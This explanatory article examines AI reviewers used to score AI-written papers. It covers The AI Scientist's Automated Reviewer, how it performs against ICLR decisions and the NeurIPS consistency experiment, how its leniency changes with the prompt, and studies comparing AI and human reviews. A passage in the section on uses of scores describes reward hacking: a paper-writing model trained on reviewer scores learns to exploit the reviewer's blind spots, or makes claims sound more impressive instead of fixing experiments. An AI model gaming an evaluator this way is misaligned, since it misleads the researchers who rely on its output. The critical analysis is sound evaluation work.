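# AI reviewers as judges of AI-written research papers

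## What does an automated reviewer do inside an AI scientist pipeline?

An AI scientist pipeline is software that takes a research project from an idea through experiments to a finished paper with little or no human work. The field is usually machine learning, because its experiments run entirely on a computer. Many pipelines include an AI reviewer, a language model prompted or trained to read a paper and write a review with scores, much as a referee for a scientific conference would.

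The AI Scientist is one of the most fully documented pipelines. The Tokyo company Sakana AI built it with researchers at the University of Oxford, the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute in Canada. The first version (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024, *The AI Scientist*) starts from a template, a small working program written by a human. The second (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025, *The AI Scientist-v2*) works without a template. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in March 2026, describes both versions.

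An AI scientist pipeline needs a way to tell good papers from bad ones, and no automatic test exists for that. Unit tests can check code, and AIDE, an earlier system that writes machine learning programs by trying many variants, can rank them by a number such as accuracy on validation data. No comparable number measures whether a paper asks a worthwhile question or draws the right conclusion from its results. The established test is the judgement of other researchers, who are scarce and slow. A conference usually takes months to return its decisions, while in 2024 The AI Scientist could already produce hundreds of papers in a week at less than $15 each. In *Nature*, Lu and colleagues call automatic evaluation at scale "a central challenge" of building such a system, and Sakana AI says it built its reviewer to evaluate papers "without exhausting human reviewers".

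Even a single chart can require many reviews. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a longer version of the *Nature* article that includes the prompts and settings, describes a test of whether a larger budget for experiments leads to better papers. The team generated six papers at each of four budgets and ran the reviewer five times on each paper, so the four points on the chart required 120 reviews.

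### From idea to manuscript

The AI Scientist works in four phases: ideas, experiments, write-up and review.

The template-based version generates ideas by prompting a language model to act as "an ambitious AI PhD student". The model gets the template code and a list of the ideas it has already produced. It returns a title, a plan of experiments and its own ratings of the idea, from 1 to 10, for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. The model rated one of its ideas, a change to diffusion models (the family behind many image generators), 9 for interestingness and 8 for both feasibility and novelty. It then looks for earlier work by sending queries to Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, which returns the abstracts of the top ten results. The model has up to ten rounds to refine the query before it must declare the idea novel or not, and the pipeline drops ideas that overlap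 heavily with published work. In the template-free version, the search comes earlier. The model drafts something closer to a grant proposal and is prompted to do at least one literature search before settling on it.

The template-based version runs up to five experiments for each idea, one after another. A coding assistant called Aider edits the template, and the program then runs for up to two hours. If it crashes, Aider gets the error message and up to four attempts to fix it. The model records notes on the results in a journal and uses them to plan the next experiment. The template-free version replaces this sequence with a search over many attempts.

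In the write-up, a language model fills in a blank conference template from the journal and the plots. It queries Semantic Scholar again, for up to 20 rounds, and writes a justification for each citation it considers. After several passes of self-editing, the finished PDF goes to The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer, which drafts five reviews and merges them into one verdict. The reviewer receives neither the code nor the experiment logs. Yamada and colleagues chose this deliberately because human reviewers also typically assess the final paper, but they mention the logs as a possible addition.

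### The judges inside the experiments

The pipeline uses other models to make choices long before that verdict. The template-free version splits the experiments into four stages: a minimal working prototype, tuning of the settings, the main research agenda, and ablations, which remove or change one component to see how much it matters. Within each stage, the pipeline builds a tree in which each node is one attempt, with a plan, a program, its results, its plots and comments on them. A child node either repairs its parent or tries to improve on it. For the papers that the team sent to a workshop in 2025, the first stage had a budget of 21 nodes and the other stages 12 each, so a full run could contain up to 57 attempts.

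When the tree has several working nodes, OpenAI's GPT-4o compares their performance figures, the course of their training and the quality of their plots, and the pipeline extends the ones it rates highest. At the end of each stage, a model picks the best node to start the next stage, and the pipeline abandons the other branches. The pipeline also repeats the winning experiment with different random seeds to produce the means and standard deviations for the paper. Before trying to improve a node, the pipeline separately prompts a model to identify the node's biggest problem. It instructs the model not to criticise a lack of statistical rigour, because a later step is meant to address that.

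A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, checks the plots. If it flags a missing legend, an unclear label or a misleading picture, the pipeline marks the node as buggy, as it does when a program crashes, and stores the comments for the next repair. During the write-up, a vision-language model also checks each figure against its caption and the sentences that refer to it, and the pipeline uses its comments in the next draft. Only the checks made before there is a manuscript can send an experiment back for repair.

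Like the Automated Reviewer, these components are language models that pass judgement, but their tasks are very different. The tree-search judge compares attempts at a single idea, and the plot checker assesses figures; neither rates a paper. The Automated Reviewer's record against human referees therefore does not show how well the other judges choose. Their choices still affect the paper, because an experiment whose numbers look good for a bad reason can win its stage. The Automated Reviewer can then assess only the text that a model wrote about that experiment.

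### The peer review behind the imitation

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and NeurIPS and ICLR are two of the most prestigious. The organisers send each submitted paper to reviewers, typically three or four researchers who know the field. Each reviewer writes a summary and a list of strengths and weaknesses, then fills in scores. The AI Scientist uses the NeurIPS review form, which has separate scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, an overall score from 1 to 10, and a rating of the reviewer's own confidence. An overall score of 1 means a very strong reject, 4 a borderline reject, 5 a borderline accept and 6 a weak accept.

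An area chair, a more senior researcher responsible for a batch of papers, reads the reviews, weighs them against each other in a meta-review, and recommends acceptance or rejection. Area chairs need not follow the average score, so an acceptance threshold, the score above which a paper counts as accepted, only approximates the actual decisions.

Yamada and colleagues reprint two reviews of the same paper from an ICLR 2025 workshop, which show the form in use. One reviewer gave the paper a 7, detailed its weaknesses, and reported a confidence of 4, defined on the form as "confident but not absolutely certain". The other gave it a 6 with a confidence of 2, which by the form's definition means the reviewer quite likely "did not understand central parts of the paper". Averaging the scores gives both reviews equal weight despite the difference in confidence.

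A paper that "passed peer review" may have been accepted to a conference's main track or to one of its workshops, which are smaller themed meetings that welcome preliminary and exploratory work and have a lower bar. Yamada and colleagues put typical acceptance rates at 60–80% for workshops and 20–30% for the main tracks of the leading conferences. At ICLR 2025, the main conference accepted 32% of submissions, and the workshop where the team sent its papers, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", accepted 70%.

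### How to measure a reviewer

Studies of AI reviewers mostly compare their decisions with human ones, and a handful of measures recur. A comparison of humans with humans serves to introduce them. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS sent roughly 10% of submissions to two independent committees. Yamada and colleagues treat one committee's decision as the truth and the other's as the attempt to match it, which gives these counts:

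| | Other committee accepted | Other committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reference committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| Reference committee rejected | 96 | 462 |

The false positive rate is the share of papers deserving rejection that a reviewer accepts, here 96 of 558, or 17%. The false negative rate is the share of papers deserving acceptance that a reviewer rejects, here 107 of 206, or 52%.

Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that match, is 73%. A committee that rejected every paper would score almost the same, matching 558 of the 764 decisions, compared with 561 for the real committee. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on acceptable papers (48% here) and unacceptable ones (83%), so always giving the same answer scores 50%. The counts above give a balanced accuracy of about 65%, while the published figure is 66%.

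The F1 score combines precision, the share of the reviewer's acceptances that are right (99 of 195), with recall, the share of acceptable papers that the reviewer accepts (99 of 206). It is their harmonic mean, twice the product divided by the sum, which is low if either one is low. Here it is 0.49. Correct rejections do not affect the score, so a lenient reviewer can have a decent F1 score and a high false positive rate.

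All of these measures apply to yes-or-no decisions. To compare the scores themselves, researchers use correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no such tendency. Correlation doesn't measure whether one reviewer gives higher scores overall. If an AI reviewer gave every paper exactly two points more than a human did, the correlation would be 1, but the AI reviewer would still accept many papers that the human rejected.

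A weakness of these definitions is that people disagree about which papers are "deserving". The two committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, more than a quarter. In most studies, a false positive is a paper that one particular group of people rejected, which doesn't establish that the paper was bad.

### Four uses of a score

How much harm a reviewer's errors do depends on how its scores are used. They do the least harm when the scores only measure finished papers. In *Nature*, Lu and colleagues ran The AI Scientist on a series of language models and found that newer models led to papers with higher scores from the Automated Reviewer. The scores had no effect on the papers in that comparison, so they could not push the papers toward the reviewer's biases. Errors can still affect the result, however. Random errors make a trend harder to detect, and a consistent bias can distort it. If the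 reviewer overrates fluent prose, and newer models write more fluently, part of the trend is an artefact.

The reviewer's score comes under pressure once the pipeline uses it to choose which papers or drafts to keep, revise or learn from. In the 2024 design of The AI Scientist, reviews help select the work that enters the pipeline's growing archive. Such a filter can keep papers because they are good or because the reviewer overrated them. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that one has a flaw the reviewer misses. A pure filter can only pick among existing papers, but the 2024 design goes slightly further because the prompt for new ideas can include the scores of earlier ones.

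An automated reviewer can also guide revision. In 2024, Lu and colleagues mentioned that a review could be used to improve the project, and Agent Laboratory, another research pipeline, scores its drafts with a model reviewer while it rewrites them. A change that raises the score is kept, whether it repairs an experiment or only makes a claim sound more impressive. Rewording takes far less work than a new experiment, and a reviewer that gets only the manuscript may not be able to tell the two apart. Revision therefore moves papers toward whatever the reviewer overrates, whereas filtering finished papers favours those features only when they happen to appear. This can lead to the Goodhart effect, in which selecting or optimising for a measure weakens its link to what it stands for.

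The pressure to score well is strongest when the reviewer's scores are used to train the writing model. CycleResearcher, for example, trains a language model to write papers using a reviewer model's scores as the reward. Revising a draft changes only that paper, but training on many scored papers stores what scored well in the model's weights. If the model earned some of its reward by exploiting a blind spot in the reviewer, it can keep doing so in every later paper, including papers that no reviewer scores.

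## How does The AI Scientist's reviewer reach a verdict, and how well does it predict conference decisions?

How much harm a reviewer does in any of these roles depends on how often it is wrong and in which direction. Yamada and colleagues tested the Automated Reviewer against real conference decisions and concluded that it performs on par with human reviewers. It matches their balanced accuracy, but does so by accepting about twice as many papers as a human committee would, and the conference rejected more than half of the extra papers.

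### Five reviews and a merger

The Automated Reviewer runs on o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. A software library extracts the text from the PDF, so the model receives the words and any numbers in tables, but not the figures. The prompt tells the model it is an AI researcher reviewing for "a prestigious ML venue" and includes the NeurIPS guidelines and the paper. The model returns a completed review form and a preliminary decision in a fixed format that a program can read.

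The pipeline repeats this five times with the same model and the same prompt. The five reviews differ only because a language model's word choice is partly random, whereas three human referees have different training and blind spots. Combining the reviews reduces the effect of that randomness, but it can't remove a mistake that o4-mini makes every time.

The same model then acts as area chair. Its instructions are to be "critical and cautious", to find consensus and to respect every reviewer's opinion. The published prompt for this step contains the five reviews and the guidelines but not the paper, so the model can't check the paper when reviewers disagree, as a human area chair could.

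The reviewer doesn't have the code or the logs, and it can't search the literature. It judges novelty from what o4-mini retained from its training, so it has no obvious way to notice when a paper repeats work that appeared after the training data ends. The process also has no rebuttal stage, in which authors answer their referees before the decision.

### The test on ICLR papers

The team tested the reviewer on papers from ICLR, which, according to Yamada and colleagues, is the only major machine learning conference that releases all its decisions, including rejections. They took 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024 and a second set from 2025. The sample sizes in their significance tests imply that the second set was about as large. They separated the 2025 papers to guard against contamination, since o4-mini's training data could have included the earlier papers and their decisions but ends before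 the 2025 decisions.

The human figures come from the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, in which two committees judged the same papers. The last row below shows the share of each pool that the reference committee or conference accepted.

| | NeurIPS 2021, committee against committee | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
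| Accuracy | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| F1 score | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| False positive rate | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| False negative rate | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Share of acceptable papers | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

The drop in balanced accuracy from 0.69 to 0.66 may reflect some contamination, but Yamada and colleagues consider its effect minimal, and the error rates mostly support them. If o4-mini's training data had included ICLR's acceptances, it should have wrongly rejected fewer of the accepted papers in the earlier years, but it wrongly rejected 17% in both periods. The whole drop comes from the model accepting more of the papers that ICLR rejected in the later period. Training data about rejections could produce that pattern, though it probably contains far more text about accepted papers than about rejected ones. The difference of 0.03 is also within the error margins.

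The 2025 rates are easier to judge as counts. Out of 100 papers with the same mix, ICLR would have accepted 44 and rejected 56:

| | ICLR accepted | ICLR rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reviewer accepts | 37 | 29 | 66 |
| Automated Reviewer rejects | 7 | 27 | 34 |

The reviewer rejects 27 of the 56 papers that ICLR rejected, which is no better than a coin toss, so its acceptances are weak evidence. Before the review, the chance that ICLR accepted a paper is 44%, and an acceptance from the reviewer raises it only to 56%. A rejection is stronger evidence, since it raises the chance that ICLR also rejected the paper from 56% to 79%. If good papers are rarer in the pool, a smaller share of the reviewer's acceptances will be right.

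A committee with the error rates from the NeurIPS experiment would accept about 31 of the same 100 papers, 21 correctly and 10 wrongly. It would reject 23 of the 44 acceptable papers, while the Automated Reviewer rejects only 7 of them. The two have the same balanced accuracy because the committee makes up for rejecting more acceptable papers by accepting fewer unacceptable ones.

Which error matters more depends on how the reviewer is used. A conference that rejects a good paper delays its authors by months. A pipeline that can write another paper for $15 loses little by discarding a good one, but if it keeps a bad one, that paper may end up in its archive or shape later work. Most of the Automated Reviewer's errors are bad papers accepted, which is the worse kind for an AI scientist pipeline.

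### How well one committee predicts another

The human figure of 0.66 does not measure how often experts are right. It draws on data that Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues collected as programme chairs of NeurIPS 2021 and describe in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*. They chose submissions at random, made a copy of each, and assigned twice the usual number of reviewers along with two area chairs. They then split these people at random into two committees, one for each copy. Neither committee knew about the experiment.

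When the first reviews came out, 882 of the duplicated papers were still under review, and the two committees disagreed on 203 of them (23%). If both committees had accepted papers at random at the same overall rate, they would have disagreed on about 35%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half (50.6%). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, a 2023 paper on the same experiment, says that if the process were rerun, roughly half of the list of accepted papers would change. A smaller experiment at the 2014 conference had given almost the same result.

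Not all of these split decisions were errors. The chairs asked area chairs about them, and 48% of the answers described a borderline paper on which the committees did not really disagree. In other cases, the committees valued the contribution differently, or one committee found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work.

Some authors put more effort into answering the reviews of whichever copy looked more likely to succeed, which may have added to the disagreement. For 50 pairs, they commented only on the copy with the higher average score.

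Yamada and colleagues left out the 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews, leaving 764 in their comparison. Authors were most likely to withdraw when both copies were headed for rejection, so this removed many of the easy cases. Counting those papers as rejections by both committees would lower the human false positive rate from 17% to 14% and raise balanced accuracy slightly, to 67%.

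Matching human performance therefore means predicting a committee's decision about as well as a second committee does, in a system where half of the acceptances depend on who reviews the paper. This is a low standard, but a fair one for a tool meant to stand in for a committee. The noise also affects the decisions used as ground truth for the Automated Reviewer, so a different ICLR committee might have accepted some of the 29 papers counted as wrong acceptances in the table. At NeurIPS, however, a second committee accepted only about 15% of the papers that the first had rejected, and noise on that scale would account for only a handful of the 29.

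### The claim of human-level performance

Sakana AI states the conclusion more strongly on its website than the *Nature* article does. The company says the Automated Reviewer "matches human performance" and that the results suggest it is as reliable as human reviewers at scoring newly written AI papers.

Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is inexact because it uses different papers from different conferences. They say no better one exists, because ICLR has never run a modern version of the consistency experiment and NeurIPS doesn't release all its rejections. They don't know how a second human committee would have done on the ICLR papers, and without that figure nobody can say whether 0.66 is good or bad for those papers.

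The rejected ICLR papers in the dataset are the original submissions, whereas the accepted ones are the final versions, which authors prepare after reading their reviews. Yamada and colleagues mention a slight bias against papers that revision could have made acceptable. The mismatch could also make the test easier than real reviewing, because revision accounts for part of the difference between the two groups. Final versions also normally include the authors' names, while the submissions are anonymous.

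The statistical tests don't establish whether the AI reviewer is as accurate as human committees. To compare accuracy fairly, the team cut each pool down to equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. On the 2025 papers, the reviewer's accuracy was then 0.660 and the human committees' was 0.663 (p = 0.921). The test found no significant difference, but with samples of this size, a true gap of five or six percentage points in either direction would still fit the data.

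The team found a significant difference only on the F1 score, where the Automated Reviewer scored 0.67 on the 2025 papers and the humans scored 0.49. But lenient reviewers tend to get higher F1 scores, and the score also depends on the share of acceptable papers in the set. A program that accepted every paper in the 2025 set would have a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 1, giving it an F1 score of 0.61, only 0.06 below the Automated Reviewer's.

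The NeurIPS pool had a much smaller share of acceptable papers, so accepting everything there would give an F1 score of only 0.42, compared with the human committees' 0.49. If the committees kept their error rates and moved to a pool like ICLR 2025, their F1 score would rise to about 0.57 without any improvement in judgement. The mix of papers therefore explains a little under half of the gap between 0.49 and 0.67, and the rest comes mostly from the reviewer's readiness to accept. Even at 0.57, the committees would score lower than the program that accepts everything. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), which studies an AI reviewer that checks software patches, reports balanced accuracy instead, partly because F1 changes with the share of wrong patches.

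The false positive rate doesn't depend on the mix of accepted and rejected papers, and it differs widely between the AI reviewer and humans. The published margin on the 2025 figure is ±0.10, which is oddly wide for about 1,000 papers. If that margin is correct, the rate is between 0.42 and 0.62, and even the lower end is more than double the human rate of 0.17.

### One instruction in the prompt

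The reviewer's leniency can vary even with o4-mini as the model. In ablations, which change one component at a time, Yamada and colleagues added a single instruction to the prompt, encouraging the model either to accept or to reject when uncertain. They also swapped in other models and merged several reviews.

| Version of the reviewer | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
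|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, base prompt | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| o4-mini, told to accept when uncertain | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| o4-mini, told to reject when uncertain | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, base prompt | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4.1, base prompt | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, base prompt | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| o4-mini, five reviews merged (the final version) | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.09 |

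Given the same prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted nearly three quarters of the papers the conference had rejected, while GPT-4o accepted almost none. Even when the model stayed the same, one instruction raised the false positive rate from 0.45 to 0.88 or lowered it to 0.18, depending on its wording. An "accept" from such a reviewer therefore means little to someone who doesn't know the model and the wording of the prompt. When Yamada and colleagues ran the reviewer on their own three workshop papers, it rated all of them below the bar with the default prompt, but rated one above it after they recalibrated the prompt for a workshop.

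The version told to reject when uncertain also provides the best evidence for the claim of human-level performance. Its false positive rate of 0.18 is almost the same as the NeurIPS committees', and it missed 41% of acceptable papers, compared with their 52%. So at a similar level of strictness, o4-mini did at least as well as people, though the same reservations about comparing different pools of papers apply.

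Yamada and colleagues nonetheless concluded that neither instruction brought a meaningful improvement, and they kept the lenient prompt. They were right about balanced accuracy (0.73 for the strict prompt, 0.72 for the base prompt) and F1 (0.61 and 0.62). But the strict prompt had higher plain accuracy, at 0.74 against 0.65, and made far fewer of the errors that matter most in a filter.

Most other additions made little difference. Giving the model the figures through a vision-language model did not help, and having it reconsider its own review once or twice did not help either. Including one sample human review in the prompt raised balanced accuracy by 0.01, but including two lowered it by 0.04. The team adopted merging five reviews because it was the only change that improved every measure.

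That final version had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 in the ablation but 0.69 in the main test on papers from 2017 to 2024. The ablation probably used a much smaller sample, because its margin of error is ±0.11, compared with ±0.04 in the main test. A sample of roughly 60 papers, half of them accepted, would give a margin that wide, whereas the main test had about 700 papers after the same balancing. Chance alone could explain the gap, since the range around 0.77 runs from 0.66 to 0.88 and includes 0.69.

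The main test is a better guide to the reviewer's performance than the ablation, where two features of the method probably inflated the result. The team compared 13 versions and took the best, and the best of 13 noisy results is usually partly luck. It also calculated balanced accuracy by randomly dropping papers from the larger group until the two groups were equal, which adds noise. The error rates in the same row imply a balanced accuracy of about 0.75 rather than 0.77. Merging three reviews scored 0.66, worse than a single review, while merging five helped, which is hard to explain unless much of the variation is noise.

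### The 2024 version

The first Automated Reviewer made different errors. Lu and colleagues built it on GPT-4o in 2024 and tested it on 500 papers from ICLR 2022. It used five rounds of self-reflection, a sample review in the prompt, five merged reviews and an area chair step.

GPT-4o's own decisions were harsh. With a sample review in the prompt, it rejected 76% of the papers the conference had accepted and accepted 4% of those it had rejected. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was lenient and accepted 95% of the papers the conference had rejected. The team therefore ignored the models' decisions and set an acceptance threshold on the overall score, at 6 for GPT-4o and 8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

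The GPT-4o reviewer, with its threshold of 6, had a balanced accuracy of 0.65, a false positive rate of 0.31 and a false negative rate of 0.39. On the 2025 papers, the o4-mini reviewer had almost the same balanced accuracy, but it rejected far fewer acceptable papers and accepted far more unacceptable ones. The comparison is loose because the papers come from different years, but the newer reviewer seems more lenient and no better at telling acceptable papers from unacceptable ones.

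The advice on how to design the reviewer also changed. In 2024, self-reflection and a sample review each added about two percentage points of accuracy, while merging five reviews made the results more consistent but not more accurate. In the later ablation, only merging five reviews helped. Either the two models need different reviewer designs, or effects this small don't replicate from one sample to the next.

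Lu and colleagues also compared review scores. The AI reviewer's score had a correlation of 0.18 with the average human score, while the scores of two human reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of 0.14. They took this to mean that the AI reviewer agrees with humans more closely than humans agree with each other. But both correlations are low, and an average is easier to match than a single score because it is less noisy.

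### Do newer models write better papers?

In *Nature*, Yamada and colleagues infer from the reviewer's higher scores for newer models that later versions of The AI Scientist will be substantially more capable. Sakana AI calls the trend "a clear scaling law".

The team plotted the average score of papers from about a dozen models against each model's release date. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in average scores (R² = 0.517). Each average covers only six papers for the template-free version, which wrote up each of three ideas twice, and three for the template-based version. The team describes the recent averages as approaching borderline quality for a workshop. This assumes that a score of 4, a borderline reject at a conference, is borderline for a workshop, and the team acknowledges that no exact conversion exists.

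The test of larger experiment budgets used Claude Sonnet 4 throughout and varied the number of nodes in the last two stages of the tree search from 4 to 32. Scores rose with the budget, but the whole chart spans only about one point of the ten-point scale, around the borderline reject score of 4. Each plotted point is based on 30 scores of only six papers, on three ideas. The published error bars treat all 30 scores as independent samples, so they are probably too narrow, because scoring the same paper repeatedly gives little information about how a new paper would score.

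Both trends depend on the assumption that a difference in score between two weak papers reflects a difference in quality. The validation checked whether the reviewer could distinguish human-written papers that ICLR accepted from those it rejected. It didn't test whether an AI-written paper that scores 4 is better than one that scores 3.

The trends are also reliable only if the reviewer's errors don't grow with the skill of the writing model. Besides writing more fluently, a newer model may describe a flawed experiment more convincingly, and a reviewer without the code or logs would have trouble detecting the flaw. *AppliedScientist* (2026), which presents a system that revises papers in response to AI reviews, treats higher scores as improvement only if the reviewer is valid. Its team compared their reviewer with human reviews of ICLR papers before using its scores.

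Some evidence does support the scores. The 2024 and 2026 reviewers both graded papers on diffusion models from the template-based system, and the two batches appear to be nearly the same:

| Model that wrote the papers | Mean score, 2024 reviewer | Mean score, 2026 reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.82 | 2.97 |
| GPT-4o | 3.70 | 2.81 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 3.32 | 2.61 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.30 | 1.30 |

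The order is the same, which is encouraging for a claim about relative quality, but every average fell by 0.7 to 1 point, and the highest score for any of these papers fell from 6 to 4. In 2024, Lu and colleagues had announced that The AI Scientist could produce papers that their reviewer scored above the acceptance threshold of a top conference. With a different reviewer, the best of these papers no longer met that threshold.

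The drop is also surprising because the 2026 reviewer was the more lenient of the two on human-written papers. Its false positive rate at ICLR may therefore overstate how readily it accepts AI-written papers, at least those of this quality.

The reviewer's scores can also be checked against the team's own reading of the papers. The team judged Claude 3.5 Sonnet's papers the best and GPT-4o's the second best, and Yamada and colleagues say that the scores confirm this. The scores do put Claude's papers first, but they put GPT-4o's second only on the diffusion topic. On the other two topics, language modelling and grokking (a sudden late improvement in how well a model generalises), the 2026 reviewer gave DeepSeek Coder's papers slightly higher averages than GPT-4o's, by 0.03 and 0.14 respectively. Llama's papers, which often lacked whole sections, came last by more than a point on every topic.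 The scores can separate a broken paper from a complete one, but the case for larger budgets depends on much smaller differences.

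## Do AI and human reviewers give the same papers the same scores?

Most papers submitted to a conference are complete, and AI reviewers tend to give complete papers much higher scores than people do. They also rank them differently. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, gave the PDFs of 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 submissions to review agents running on GPT-5.1 and Claude. GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude gave 6.1, while the conference's human reviewers gave 4.3.

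The AI scores had a correlation of 0.15 with the human scores and 0.49 with each other. Human reviewers don't agree much with each other either. In the 2024 test of The AI Scientist, their scores had a correlation of 0.14.

This noise limits the correlation between AI and human scores. Even if both responded to the same qualities in a paper, the expected correlation would be the square root of 0.14 × 0.49, or about 0.26. Averaging four human reviews reduces the noise and raises the limit to about 0.44. The observed correlation of 0.15 is below both limits, which suggests that the AI reviewers respond partly to something that people don't. But with only 60 papers, the data fit any true correlation between about −0.1 and 0.4.

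Whether better papers get higher scores matters more than whether scores are inflated, because a conference can correct for inflation by raising its acceptance threshold, but that wouldn't fix a poor ranking.

### Predicting the conference's decision

Baumann and colleagues also looked at reviews that ICLR's own reviewers had submitted. Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, had labelled 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated. For 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind, the team compared how well the average AI score and the average human score predicted acceptance.

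The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Like correlation, the AUC doesn't change if every score is raised by the same amount. It was 0.822 for the human scores and 0.710 for the AI scores.

The comparison favours the human scores, because area chairs read them before deciding. Area chairs also read the AI-generated reviews, but a typical paper had about four reviews and only one in five was AI-generated, so the human average usually came from more reviews. The AI figure is also hard to interpret because a person submitted each of those reviews and may have chosen the score, even if a model wrote the text.

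*PaperScorer* (2026) avoids both problems by running models on papers after the decisions were made. GPT-5.5 reached an AUC of 0.693 on ICLR decisions, and a model trained to predict acceptance reached 0.759. A fair human comparison would use scores from a second group of reviewers whom the area chair never consulted. Those scores would probably have an AUC below 0.822, so the true gap between human and AI reviewers is likely smaller than it looks.

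An AI reviewer's score can depend more on the model than on the paper. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) gave the same 150 papers to six AI reviewers, including Google's Argon, each time with a statement that the authors had used no AI. The reviewers' average ratings ranged from 3.95 to 8.43. Three of the six rated at least 96% of the papers a weak accept or better, and Argon did so for 80%. By its own figures, ICLR (2026) accepted 27.4% of valid submissions that year (5,355 of 19,525).

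### The case for AI reviews

The studies most favourable to AI reviewers examine the text of their reviews rather than the scores. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists from the physical, biological and health sciences, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals.

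Raters first decided whether each criticism was correct. They then rated the significance of the correct ones and, for those at least marginally significant, judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. On a composite of all three judgments, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, while the best-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the best-rated humans. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than those humans did, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported.

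About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points had no counterpart in any human review. On a paper about speeding up molecular simulations, one human reviewer asked for a comparison with another common method. An AI reviewer opened the submitted code and found that it passed a matrix straight to a standard solver, with no safeguard in case the solver failed.

The design helped the AI reviewers in two ways. They could raise at most five criticisms per paper and averaged 4.2, while human reviewers averaged 8.8. A short list of strong points gets a higher percentage than a long list that also includes small ones. Kim and colleagues also had the models attach quotations and comments to each criticism, which the journals' referees had no reason to do. This would have raised the models' ratings for evidence and may have shown the raters which criticisms came from a machine.

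King and Worthington (2026) make a stronger claim in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They used 134 human reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on drafts before journal submission. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same drafts twice, once with the guidelines given to the human reviewers and once with a purpose-built prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 then judged which review was better, so that the judge and the AI reviewer came from different companies.

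According to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*, GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in every pair. Three former journal editors judged ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time, which would be 26 of 30 judgements if each editor judged all ten. The editors' preference is strong, but the sample is very small. King and Worthington report that the AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate, whereas Kim and colleagues found more errors in AI reviews than in those of the best human reviewer. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the models, papers and checking methods differ. In *The Machine Starts*, Musgrave calls the Harvard paper provocative but overclaimed.

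King and Worthington did not compare scores or decisions. The service asks reviewers to help the author revise and tells them not to focus on whether the paper meets a particular standard. King and Worthington also did not measure whether the advice led to better papers.

Other comparisons are mixed. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In another study, of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

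The largest trial took place at AAAI-26, a general AI conference, which added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. According to Baumann and colleagues' summary of the trial report by Biswas and colleagues, survey participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors and raising points they had not considered. They also found the AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues and contain technical errors. They saw the AI and human reviews as "complementary rather than interchangeable".

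### Good criticisms with uninformative scores

A criticism can be correct and useful without indicating whether the paper deserves acceptance. All 82 papers in the study by Kim and colleagues were published in *Nature* or a sister journal, although their reviewers had found many real problems. To turn a list of problems into a score, a reviewer has to decide which ones are serious, weigh them against the paper's contribution, and compare the paper with others competing for the same places. An AI reviewer usually gets one paper at a time and can compare it only with what it retained from training.

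AI reviewers have particular trouble judging how serious a problem is. Kim and colleagues list 16 recurring weaknesses in AI reviews, three of which account for most of the incorrect criticisms: limited knowledge of the methods of particular subfields, losing track of material across long papers and supplementary files, and treating minor issues as major ones. Treating minor issues as major can distort the score even when every individual observation is accurate.

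Some criticisms also fit almost any paper. In the simulation by Baumann and colleagues, the phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. The team also compared whole reviews by converting each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording. The average similarity between reviews of different papers was 0.470 among human reviews, 0.553 among Claude's and 0.646 among GPT-5.1's. A question that applies equally to a strong paper and a weak one can still help both authors, but it gives no reason to score the papers differently.

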